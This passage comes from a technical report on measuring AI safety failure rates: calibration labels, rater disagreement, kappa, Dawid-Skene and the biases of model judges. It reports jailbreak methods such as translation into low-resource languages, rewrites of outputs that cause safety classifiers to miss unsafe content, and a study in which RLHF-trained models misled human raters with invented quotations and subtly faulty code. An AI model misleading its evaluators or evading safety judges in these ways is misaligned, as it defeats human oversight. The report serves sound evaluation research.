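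*Calibration Is Not Verification* (Rahali, Wang and Liu, 2026) states this dependence on the labels in its theorem, which limits the probability that an answer keeps any claim "unsupported by the reference labels". The paper studies answers merged from several models' drafts and scores each claim by how strongly the drafts support it. At a 90% target on biographies, the method kept 3.1% of the supported claims. Across the six targets, between 30% and 75% of answers were empty, and an empty answer counts as fully supported. If a developer relaxes the labelling standard to keep more text, the system becomes more useful and the nominal guarantee stays the same.

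Language models now supply many of the calibration labels too. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) filters claims that models make about images, and GPT-5.4 decides which claims are factual in two of its three tasks. With 400 calibration prompts and a nominal risk of 10%, the paper's bound guarantees that at least 83% of retained claims are factual on average, after an allowance for testing many thresholds. One human reviewer agreed with GPT-5.4 on 86% of 372 claims. Some of the disagreements may be the reviewer's mistakes, but a 14% disagreement rate is large compared with a 17% limit on risk. That rate also covers all claims, and the rate among retained claims may differ. If a filter kept half of the claims and all the disagreements were among them, the reviewer would dispute GPT-5.4's labels on 28% of the claims users see.

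*C-SafeGen* (2026) goes further by using a guardrail model, a classifier that sorts outputs into safety levels, to define the risk itself. It certifies an upper bound on this risk for a given way of generating text, and identifies settings that keep the risk below a chosen limit. Both guarantees apply to the rate at which the guardrail flags outputs. That rate could be far below the failure rate if the developer also used the guardrail as a filter, because the filter would already have removed most of the failures the guardrail can recognise.

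### Combining judge labels with a few human ones

Human labels are expensive, and a small calibration set leads to a conservative and unstable threshold. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, add a large set of machine-labelled examples but still define the risk by human labels. At each threshold setting, they estimate the risk from the machine labels, correct it by the bias measured on the human-labelled examples, and compute an upper confidence bound on the result. They then search for the threshold as before. The bound holds even if the machine labels are poor, though they then bring little benefit. Accurate machine labels make it tighter than a bound from the human labels alone.

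Simply pooling the two sets would not have this property. With 200 human labels and 20,000 judge labels, the judge's labels would almost entirely determine the pooled risk, which would therefore include the judge's bias. The experiments cover image classification and deciding when a language model can stop reading a text early, so they do not show how much a judge of harmful outputs would save.

Another option is to use machine labels to design the prediction sets and reserve human labels for setting the final threshold. *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests this on human ratings, using 400 ratings from a language model, 100 examples rated by both humans and the model, and 400 separate human-rated examples for the final threshold. Errors in the model's ratings can make the sets larger than necessary, but the coverage guarantee still applies to human ratings.

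Some methods instead accept a judge's verdict only when the judge is confident enough. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes two of them, Trust or Escalate and SCOPE, for judges that compare pairs of answers. Both guarantee a level of agreement with humans among the accepted verdicts. Applied to failure labels, such a guarantee would limit the bias only loosely, as any agreement rate does, and someone would still have to label the outputs on which the judge abstained.

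All three approaches treat the human labels as correct. Feng and colleagues, who also certify models with a judge and a small human-labelled set, say that subjective tasks such as safety remain unsolved because human disagreement makes the reference labels noisy too. They suggest that future methods may have to model the true label as a quantity that nobody observes directly.

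## Human raters: unclear criteria, disagreement and mistakes

So far, we have assumed that testers can treat a careful human label as the truth and check everything else against it. But the criterion may allow more than one answer, raters who understand it may still disagree about an output, and anyone can overlook a failure. These problems need different remedies. For example, adding a third rater can catch a failure that two tired raters missed, but it can't make a vague criterion precise.

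### The same outputs under three criteria

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to an assistant, and the assistant complies in some way with 60 of them. Of those answers, 25 contain specific and usable help, and 2 contain something that a person with a search engine would not have found.

| Failure criterion | Failures | Failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any compliance | 60 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
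| Specific, usable help | 25 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Help beyond a search engine | 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |

All three bounds are valid, and no rater has made a mistake. A developer with a 1% limit meets it only under the last rule.

Many tests of jailbreaks have used the broadest rule, often by searching responses for stock refusal phrases and counting every response without one as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues argue in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that this greatly exaggerates the harm. For example, the inventors of an attack that translates the request into Scots Gaelic reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried the attack, the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

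Their alternative is a rubric for specific and usable help. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Refusals therefore score zero, and so does compliant nonsense. To get a failure rate from these scores, the tester still has to choose a cutoff. A vague but very convincing answer, rated 2 for specificity and 5 for convincingness, scores 0.625. It is a failure if the cutoff is 0.5 and acceptable if the cutoff is 0.75.

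Souly and colleagues compared scoring methods with human opinion by paying five people to rate four models' responses to 17 jailbreaks, and took the median rating as correct. Across 1,361 responses, phrase-matching scores were on average 0.48 higher than the human median on a scale from 0 to 1, while the rubric's scores were 0.01 higher. Phrase-matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, because jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals often make its answers worse.

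Recent tests still show a large gap between scoring methods. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the results in several ways. Attacks that translated the request into languages such as Zulu and Guarani succeeded in 96.0% of 150 cases when any response without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7% when a Qwen3 model applied the StrongREJECT instructions. In a set of 50 of the responses, 31 only translated the request back into English.

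Part of that gap could be judge error, since both scorers were automated. Neither rule is simply a stricter version of the other. For attacks that use persuasion on the Vicuna model, phrase-matching counted successes on 46 of 50 requests and the Qwen3 judge on all 50. If both scored the same responses, at least four requests drew answers that the judge rated useful even though they contained a refusal phrase, which can happen when a model apologises and then helps anyway.

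Another weakness of a rule that counts any compliance as a failure is that it assumes the request is harmful. The prompt set whose political requests Chouldechova and colleagues found mostly borderline also contains questions about how to use adult dating apps and how adult website subscriptions work. In some of its categories, models complied with 80% to 94% of the unaltered prompts. A rater who applied the rule correctly would mark every such answer as a failure, so the high rates mainly reflect what the prompt writers chose to ask.

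The search-engine rule is the hardest to apply, because the label depends on something outside the output. Souly and colleagues chose prompts that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. Under a search-engine rule, hardly any response to their prompts would be a failure, however detailed. But if saving an attacker an hour counts as help, perhaps many would be. The criterion has to specify who is searching and for how long. The rater also has to do the search or guess its result. At an hour each, the 60 compliant answers in the table would take 60 hours to check.

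Raters can rarely test whether dangerous instructions work. In an audit of judges by Schwinn and colleagues, human raters counted a response as harmful if it complied with the request, even if its instructions would not work.

### When more than one label is defensible

Even a carefully chosen criterion leaves borderline cases. Suppose the criterion forbids "instructions for producing toxic gas", and an assistant warns a user which cleaning products never to mix. A thoughtful rater could reasonably call this a failure, because it names the ingredients, or good safety advice.

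Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater can consider more than one label reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues attribute it to missing context, such as who is asking and in what culture, and to incomplete definitions of words like "toxic". Most labelling tasks make raters pick exactly one label, a format known as forced choice, which hides the indeterminacy. Raters can instead tick every label they consider reasonable, which gives a response set.

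Forcing raters to choose one label hides how many would have accepted either. Suppose 20% of raters think that only "failure" is a reasonable label for an output, 50% think that only "not a failure" is, and 30% would accept either. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, 35% of all raters answer "failure". The result would be the same if every rater accepted only one label and 35% chose "failure". But half of the raters consider "failure" a reasonable label in the first case, compared with 35% in the second. A company that blocks any output that at least half of its raters could reasonably call a failure would therefore block this one only in the first case.

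Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels can't distinguish between such cases unless the task offers a label for every combination of reasonable answers. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option is enough, provided raters are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

The problem gets worse when testers use the labels to check a judge, because people and models may decide borderline cases differently. Suppose the human raters and the judge agree on which 50 of 1,000 outputs are borderline, but the humans pass all 50 and the judge flags them all. The judge's FPR on the calibration set would then be about 5%, even though it interprets the criterion exactly as the humans do.

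Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using nine commercial language models as judges on eleven rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked each judge for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item. For each of several measures of agreement with human labels, they selected the judge that scored best, then tested how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property is. Judges selected on forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected on response sets.

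A forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge of whether summaries were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The judges differed greatly in which label they chose when they found both acceptable. When a judge chose the negative label, it would also have accepted the positive one in 10% to 53% of cases, depending on the judge.

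The existing datasets held only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated a range of human response sets that could have produced them. Their 31% is the worst result across these scenarios, and nobody knows which scenario matches real raters. Finding out need not take many new labels, though. In the experiments, collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items was enough to select judges almost as well as complete response sets did.

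### Measuring disagreement

Other disagreements are between people who each have a firm view. The DICES dataset, which Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to record such differences in safety ratings instead of averaging the ratings. In one part, 123 raters of varied age, gender and ethnicity judged the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. The dataset keeps every rating along with the rater's demographic group, so researchers can compare ways of combining the ratings.

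Few safety testers can afford more than a hundred raters per output, and with only a few, the label depends partly on which raters are chosen. If 30% of a large pool would call a conversation unsafe, a majority of five raters drawn at random will call it unsafe 16% of the time. If 60% would call it unsafe, a majority of five will still call it safe 32% of the time.

How rater disagreement affects a confidence bound depends on how the tester assigns raters. If the tester randomly draws a new panel from the pool for each output, the chance of drawing lenient raters is part of the sampling, and the usual bound covers the rate at which randomly drawn panels flag outputs. More often, the same few people label the whole test set. The bound then applies to the rate at which those people flag outputs. Another team could get a different rate from the same outputs, and labelling more outputs does not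 reduce this difference.

Testers commonly summarise disagreement between two raters with a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if they flagged outputs at their actual rates but without regard to content:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

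It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters each flag 20 of 1,000 outputs, and 8 of those outputs are flagged by both. Each rater flags 12 outputs that the other passes, so they disagree on 24 outputs and agree on 97.6%. If they flagged outputs at random at the same rate, both would flag an output with probability 0.02 × 0.02 and both would pass it with probability 0.98 × 0.98, for a chance agreement of 96.08%. Kappa is therefore (0.976 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.39. The 97.6% agreement comes almost entirely from outputs that both raters passed. When one rater flags an output, the other also flags it only 40% of the time.

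The tester has to turn these labels into a single count. Requiring both flags gives 8 failures and an upper bound of 1.4%. If either flag is enough, there are 32 failures and the bound is 4.3%.

Kappa depends on how common failures are, not only on how good the raters are. Suppose two raters each catch 80% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of other outputs, and their mistakes are independent. Their kappa is 0.63 if half of the outputs are failures but 0.22 if 1% are. A kappa measured on a balanced practice set is therefore a poor guide to the kappa to expect on realistic traffic, and a low value on realistic traffic doesn't prove that the raters are careless. Kappa also can't detect errors that raters share, so two raters who miss exactly the same failures and agree on every other output have a kappa of 1.

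### Combining several raters

The simplest way to combine raters is a majority vote. If three raters each miss 30% of failures independently, the majority misses a failure when at least two of them do, which has a probability of

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

Taking the majority vote of three raters has tripled the labour and removed a little over a quarter of the misses. It reduces false alarms much more. If the raters err independently and each has a false-alarm rate of 2%, the majority's rate is 0.12%, as it would be for a judge's repeated votes. Majority voting thus mostly removes the errors that push a measured failure rate up and leaves many of those that push it down. When each rater overlooks more than half of the failures, voting makes misses more common. For example, if each rater independently misses 60% of failures, the majority misses 65%.

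If the three raters all miss the same cases, the majority vote still misses 30%. Raters can make the same mistakes without conferring, because some failures are harder to see than others. Suppose three raters each resemble the earlier judge that caught most blatant failures but few subtle ones, and missed 20% overall. If their mistakes were fully independent, a majority vote would miss 10.4%. But usually at least two of the three miss a subtle failure, so the majority vote misses 18.5%, barely less than one rater alone.

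A majority vote also gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how good each rater is without any reference labels. (Their example was a group of anaesthetists who assessed the same patients.) The input is a table of who gave which label to which item. For failures and non-failures, the method runs like this:

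1. Make a first guess at each output's probability of being a failure, such as the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Treating those probabilities as correct, estimate the overall failure rate and each rater's TPR and FPR.
3. Treating those rates as correct, recompute each output's probability of being a failure with Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The result is a failure probability for each output, two error rates for each rater and an estimate of the overall failure rate.

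To see what step 3 does, suppose the current estimates are a failure rate of 1% and, for each of three raters, a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 2%. The odds that an output with two flags and one pass is a failure are

(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.70 / 0.02)² × (0.30 / 0.98) ≈ 3.8

which is a probability of 79%. An output with a single flag has a probability of about 3%. A majority vote would round these to 100% and 0%. The model can also infer that some failures got no flags at all, so its estimated failure rate can be higher than the share of outputs that anyone flagged.

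The Dawid–Skene model's estimates depend on the assumption that, among outputs with the same true label, raters make mistakes independently of one another. Suppose 10,000 outputs include 100 failures, and three raters all flag the same 70 and pass the same 30, with no false alarms. Because the raters agree on every output, the model fits their ratings perfectly with three flawless raters and a failure rate of 0.7%, when each rater's TPR is in fact 70% and the failure rate is 1%. Collecting more ratings from these raters would not correct the estimate.

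*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that without such an assumption, testers who know only how often each judge gives each score generally can't recover the true scores, even with unlimited data and however many judges they add. The paper studies language models as judges, but the argument applies to people as well. For example, a flagged rate of 2.78% could come from a perfect labeller and a 2.78% failure rate, from a system that never fails and a labeller with an FPR of 2.78%, or from many combinations in between.

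Ranking systems is easier than estimating their absolute failure rates, but a bound requires the absolute rate. With two possible scores, a single judge is enough to rank the systems if its error rates are the same for every system and it doesn't have the labels backwards. Vossler and colleagues also fit a statistical model that treats the judges as independent, though they acknowledge that real judges' scores are probably correlated.

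### Outputs that win raters over

Raters can also all make the same mistake when an output misleads them. Developers often train models on human approval, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model can earn that approval with a wrong answer that seems right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch.

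The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The raters were 35 freelancers with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python. Raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF training. The models were from 2023 and 2024 and were small, with about seven billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers tried two training rewards, one based on human ratings of similar answers and one based on general preferences between chatbots.

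Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models hardly became more accurate. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted the later answers far more often. (Wen and colleagues call an accepted wrong answer a "false positive". In this report's terms it is a missed failure, so one minus their rate is the raters' TPR.)

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Accepted after RLHF | Raters' TPR |
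|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

On the programming task, raters spent slightly longer on the later outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But the trained model's wrong programs were more tangled, so raters relied on their tests, and in the cases Wen and colleagues examined, faulty programs could pass every test a rater wrote. On the reading task, the trained models invented more plausible quotations and statistics and contradicted themselves less.

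If raters on the programming task found no failures in 3,000 outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate, corrected for their TPR, would be 0.14% for the model before training and 0.19% after. On the reading task with the general reward, the bound would be 0.19% before training and 0.34% after.

Later work has cast doubt on the cause of this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code. In the reading task, the training had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward only how an argument sounded. In the programming task, about a third of the prompts were also cut off.

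The critics then repeated the reading-task training with the general reward, using a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the warning sign in the original training, reward rising without accuracy, disappeared. They report in their ICLR blog post that it also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened text, though accuracy then stayed near chance. The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the information, since real raters can't read everything either. But their paper had presented its training as standard practice.

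The critics did not rerun the human study, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Their findings undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF had this effect, and probably the claimed size of the effect too. However, the measurements of the raters are still valid. The same people, under the same time limits, caught far fewer of one model's errors than of another's. A human TPR therefore depends on both the raters and the outputs, whatever made the outputs persuasive.

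### What careful labelling can achieve

Human labels can still be useful. Many of the results above come from hurried raters, vague questions or both, and testers can change those conditions.

Clear rubrics seem to help a good deal. Souly and colleagues compared several automated scorers with five human raters. Two of the scorers used prompts that asked broadly how harmful a response was or whether it violated ethical, legal or safety guidelines, and their scores differed from the human median by 0.26 and 0.21 on average. The StrongREJECT rubric, which asks separately about refusal, specificity and persuasiveness, reduced the difference to 0.08. This evidence concerns how models follow instructions, not how people do, and the rubric's designers also wrote the human task. But Souly and colleagues also helped the human raters directly, by keeping only questions with factually verifiable answers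 that were detailed enough for a person to grade easily. Guerdan and colleagues add that fully specifying a task can reduce the number of ratings each item needs.

More time and better tools can also reduce labelling errors. The correct answers in the reading task came from panels of three to five people without a time limit. The programs were checked against an average of 34 tests per problem, whereas raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple ones. If a failure criterion can be checked mechanically like this, persuasive writing has no effect on the label. Better labels during training may also prevent some rater mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead of imitations of human approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled raters far less often.

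Expert raters are harder to assess because their labels are usually the reference. Vossler and colleagues describe agreement among several human experts as the current gold standard, effective but too expensive to use at scale. Mohri and Hashimoto relied on their own judgement, relabelling their data after finding extensive errors by crowdworkers.

Adjudication often reduces error the most for a given amount of labelling effort. Two people label everything, and a more experienced reader, with more time, settles the outputs on which they differ. In the kappa example, that means 24 outputs out of 1,000. If the two raters each miss 30% of failures independently, both miss 9%, and an adjudicator who always decides correctly catches the rest. A majority vote of three ordinary raters would miss 21.6% and need a full third set of labels. The adjudicator's reasons can also reveal gaps in the criterion,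 although the raters then have to revisit outputs they labelled under the old wording.

The money and time needed for human labelling vary widely with the care taken. The five-person panel in the StrongREJECT study cost $2,500 for 1,361 responses. At the same price per response, labelling 3,000 outputs for a zero-failure test would cost about $5,500. Reading each of those outputs once for ten minutes, the limit for the programming raters, would take 500 hours.

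Adjudication doesn't recheck the outputs that both raters passed. There are 968 of these in the kappa example, and a single failure among them adds 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, which is the entire limit in a 0.1% guarantee. If the raters tend to miss the same things, someone with more time or different expertise has to reread some of these outputs too.

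## Model judges and automated classifiers: systematic errors

A language-model judge receives a prompt containing the failure criterion, usually expanded into a rubric, along with the user's request, the assistant's output and sometimes a correct answer for comparison. It then writes a verdict or a score. A trained classifier usually computes a probability that the output is a failure. If the result is a number, the tester has to choose a threshold above which an output is flagged.

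The threshold can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose a judge scores outputs from 0 to 1, and the system it grades fails 1% of the time.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 6% | 6.84% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 2% | 2.78% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.3% | 0.90% |

The system and the judge are the same in every row, but the highest threshold makes the flagged rate lower than the true failure rate. The rubric's wording can have a similar effect. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four models a strict rubric and then a lenient one. Between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The judges were following instructions, so these changes aren't errors, but they show that a flagged rate is hard to interpret without the exact rubric and threshold.

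### Why testers use judges

Model judges cost much less than human labellers. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), judges scored sixteen responses to each prompt, which cost about 13 cents per prompt with Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, labelling 3,000 outputs would cost about $25, compared with roughly $5,500 at the rates of the five-person StrongREJECT panel. The same study tested decision models, which return probabilities without writing any text. One of them, with a correct answer supplied by GPT-5.6, would label 3,000 outputs for about a dollar. At the other extreme, labelling by oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour (*Metric Match*, 2026).

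Judges can also be very consistent. When Subramanian sent 50 requests repeatedly to five decision models, they gave the same verdict 96% to 100% of the time. (Consistency isn't accuracy, of course, since a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.)

On ordinary outputs, model judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *PRBench* (2025) had models and experts check whether answers to professional questions met each item of a rubric. Cohen's kappa was about 0.60 between an expert and either o4-mini or GPT-4.1, and 0.59 between two experts.

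Agreement can be higher still when the judge is given the correct answer. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 graded 70,431 answers to mathematics questions with the correct answers in front of it, and agreed with a rule-based checker on 99.31% of them. In the 483 disagreements, GPT-5 accepted the answer 351 times and rejected it 132 times. *KCSAT-ML* concludes that the judge has no systematic tendency either way. However, if the checker was right each time, GPT-5's grading understates the share of wrong answers by 0.31 percentage points. This error hardly matters for a mathematics score, but it is three times the limit in a guarantee that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

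### Judges that lean one way

A safety judge often makes one kind of mistake much more than the other. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge with human annotators on 500 responses from audio-language models. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 responses that the humans called unsafe and 43 of the 314 that they called safe, for a TPR of 98.4% and an FPR of 13.7%. It often flagged harmless responses because of their topic. The paper therefore treats its reported attack success rates as upper bounds. This is reasonable for attacks that often succeed, but a judge with the same error rates would flag 14.5% of the outputs of a system that fails 1% of the time.

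Other judges err in the opposite direction: in *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar all missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. Fanar missed about fourteen violations for every false alarm with one prompt and twenty with another, though adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut the ratio to about five.

One judge in that study also had a safety filter that made it refuse to grade some responses, and it refused more often when the response was a violation. If testers drop ungraded outputs, the measured failure rate falls. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are failures, and a judge refuses to grade 20 of the failures and 10 of the others but labels the rest perfectly. The measured rate is then 30 out of 970, or 3.1%, instead of 5%. Counting every ungraded output as a failure gives 6%, which is too high,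 but an upper bound calculated this way remains valid.

### Tone, format and length

A judge's accuracy can also depend on how an output is written. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite outputs in three different styles, which had almost no effect on human judgments. With one style, the share of unsafe outputs missed by three safety classifiers rose by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points, while another style slightly improved the accuracy of every judge tested. If a judge's TPR falls from 80% to 56% because a new version of an assistant writes differently, zero flags in 3,000 outputs support an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.18% instead of 0.125%.

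Answer length also affects judges' accuracy. In Subramanian's tests on pairs of answers, accuracy fell when the worse answer was the more elaborate one, by about 11 percentage points for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and by 13 to 33 points for the decision models. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 8% to 13% of the verdicts of the strongest decision models and 39% of those of the weakest. Testers can remove most of this order effect by running each comparison in both orders, but they can't do so when labelling one output at a time.

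### Preference for a model's own outputs

A model might rate its own answers highly because they are better. To separate quality from favouritism, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank the seven other models gave it and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it.

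All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Removing the rubric did not eliminate this self-preference, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced it only slightly. The preference was smaller in 200 simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

The comparison was with other models, not doctors, so we can't tell from it which judge was right about any particular answer. Ranks also don't translate directly into a TPR or an FPR. But favouritism could easily lead to missed failures, because a model that has learned a false claim may both write it into an answer and accept it when grading.

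Using a different model as the judge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measured how similar the mistakes of nine judges were to those of 39 other models, then had the judges mark free-text answers to exam questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A developer who grades a new model with one of its older models, as OpenAI does in its release forecasts, should expect some bias of this kind.

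### Tasks the judge cannot do itself

A judge without a reference answer often has to work out the right answer to recognise a wrong one. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) collected 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 56.6% of pairs and solved 54.6% of the same questions itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% on both tasks. The two scores differed more within individual subjects. For example, all the models tested were better at writing correct code than at recognising it.

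Judges have improved as models have become better at solving problems. On the same pairs, Subramanian measured scores of 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4%. Subramanian's scoring is a little more generous than that of Tan and colleagues, who gave no credit when a judge changed its verdict after the answers swapped places.

Supplying a reference answer can greatly help a weak judge. One small decision model's score on JudgeBench rose from 66.6% to 88.0% after GPT-5.6 wrote a reference answer for each question. But on a broader set of tasks, the strongest decision model's score fell from 87.0% to 81.8% when it was asked only whether an answer agreed with the reference. Many safety failures have no reference answer, such as a response that demeans someone or gives slightly too much detail about a weapon.

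Checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) suggests that smaller models may be able to check proofs they could not write, though they were up to 25% less self-consistent than frontier models.

A judge that can solve a problem may still grade other people's attempts badly. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, as graders of 224 exam solutions written by high-school students. Models now solve such problems almost perfectly, and these judges also had the reference solution and marking scheme, but their scores were still off by at least two points in 26% to 49% of cases. They did better on solutions written by language models, where 13% to 43% of scores were off by that much. A second human grader was never off by that much in a sample of 50, which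 gives a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the human rate of such errors.

Mao and colleagues reviewed 64 of Gemini 3 Pro's large errors and found that the most common type was misjudging how serious a mistake was, often by giving credit for reasoning that wasn't there. A safety judge that gives this kind of unearned credit could miss failures in outputs that look roughly right.

### An audit of safety judges under attack

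Developers usually check a safety judge on a fixed set of typical outputs, then use it on the more unusual ones that attacks produce. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an ICML paper, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges work on such outputs. They sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five types of attack, which ranged from simply making the request to automatically searching through many variations of it.

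A version of the StrongREJECT judge screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged. They rated each response from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid outside labellers to do the rest. They reviewed 90 of the outside labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

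People rated 1,437 of the responses (21.6%) harmful and 5,205 (78.4%) harmless. (The paper swaps the two percentages.) Nearly four fifths of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were therefore false alarms. A stricter human definition of harm probably doesn't explain this, since the labellers could rate instructions harmful even if they wouldn't work.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier. They used 2,746 of the labelled responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better, reported as 57% in one place in the paper and 53% in another. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the response. When the attack was just a direct request, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from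 the larger Gemma model.

Changing the threshold would not have helped much. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold, and it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for random scores. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's responses, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

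People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so these results do not show that safety judges are right only half the time in general. The sample left out the plain refusals and other obviously safe responses that make up most of the output of a typical attack. Suppose a screen flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, and a second judge is right on 55% of those and 99% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 94.6%. A developer who checked this judge against human labels on all the responses could report 95% agreement, while an auditor who checked only the flagged ones could report that it was close to chance.

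The audit measures how well one judge can check another's flags, and these judges did it badly. It can't measure how many failures the judges miss among responses that nobody labelled. The judges were open classifiers, one of them built on Llama 2 from 2023, so a current frontier model might do better.

### Why adding judges may not help

Taking a vote among several judges may not correct their errors. In the audit, averaging the judges' scores did not produce a clear relationship with the human ratings. For several of the 100 requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

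Schwinn and colleagues also measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that the other three judges got wrong. If the judges' mistakes were independent, this would match the judge's usual accuracy. For three of the four judges, it fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. Some of this drop could come from a shared tendency to flag too much. Suppose each judge flags 80% of harmful responses and 70% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are otherwise independent. Each would be right 55% of the time on a balanced sample, but only 31% of the time when the other three are wrong, because most of those responses are harmless. A majority vote wouldn't fix this, since most of the judges would usually flag a harmless response.

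Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

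Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected correct answers that differed from its own.

Statisticians express the cost of shared errors as an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors,

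effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

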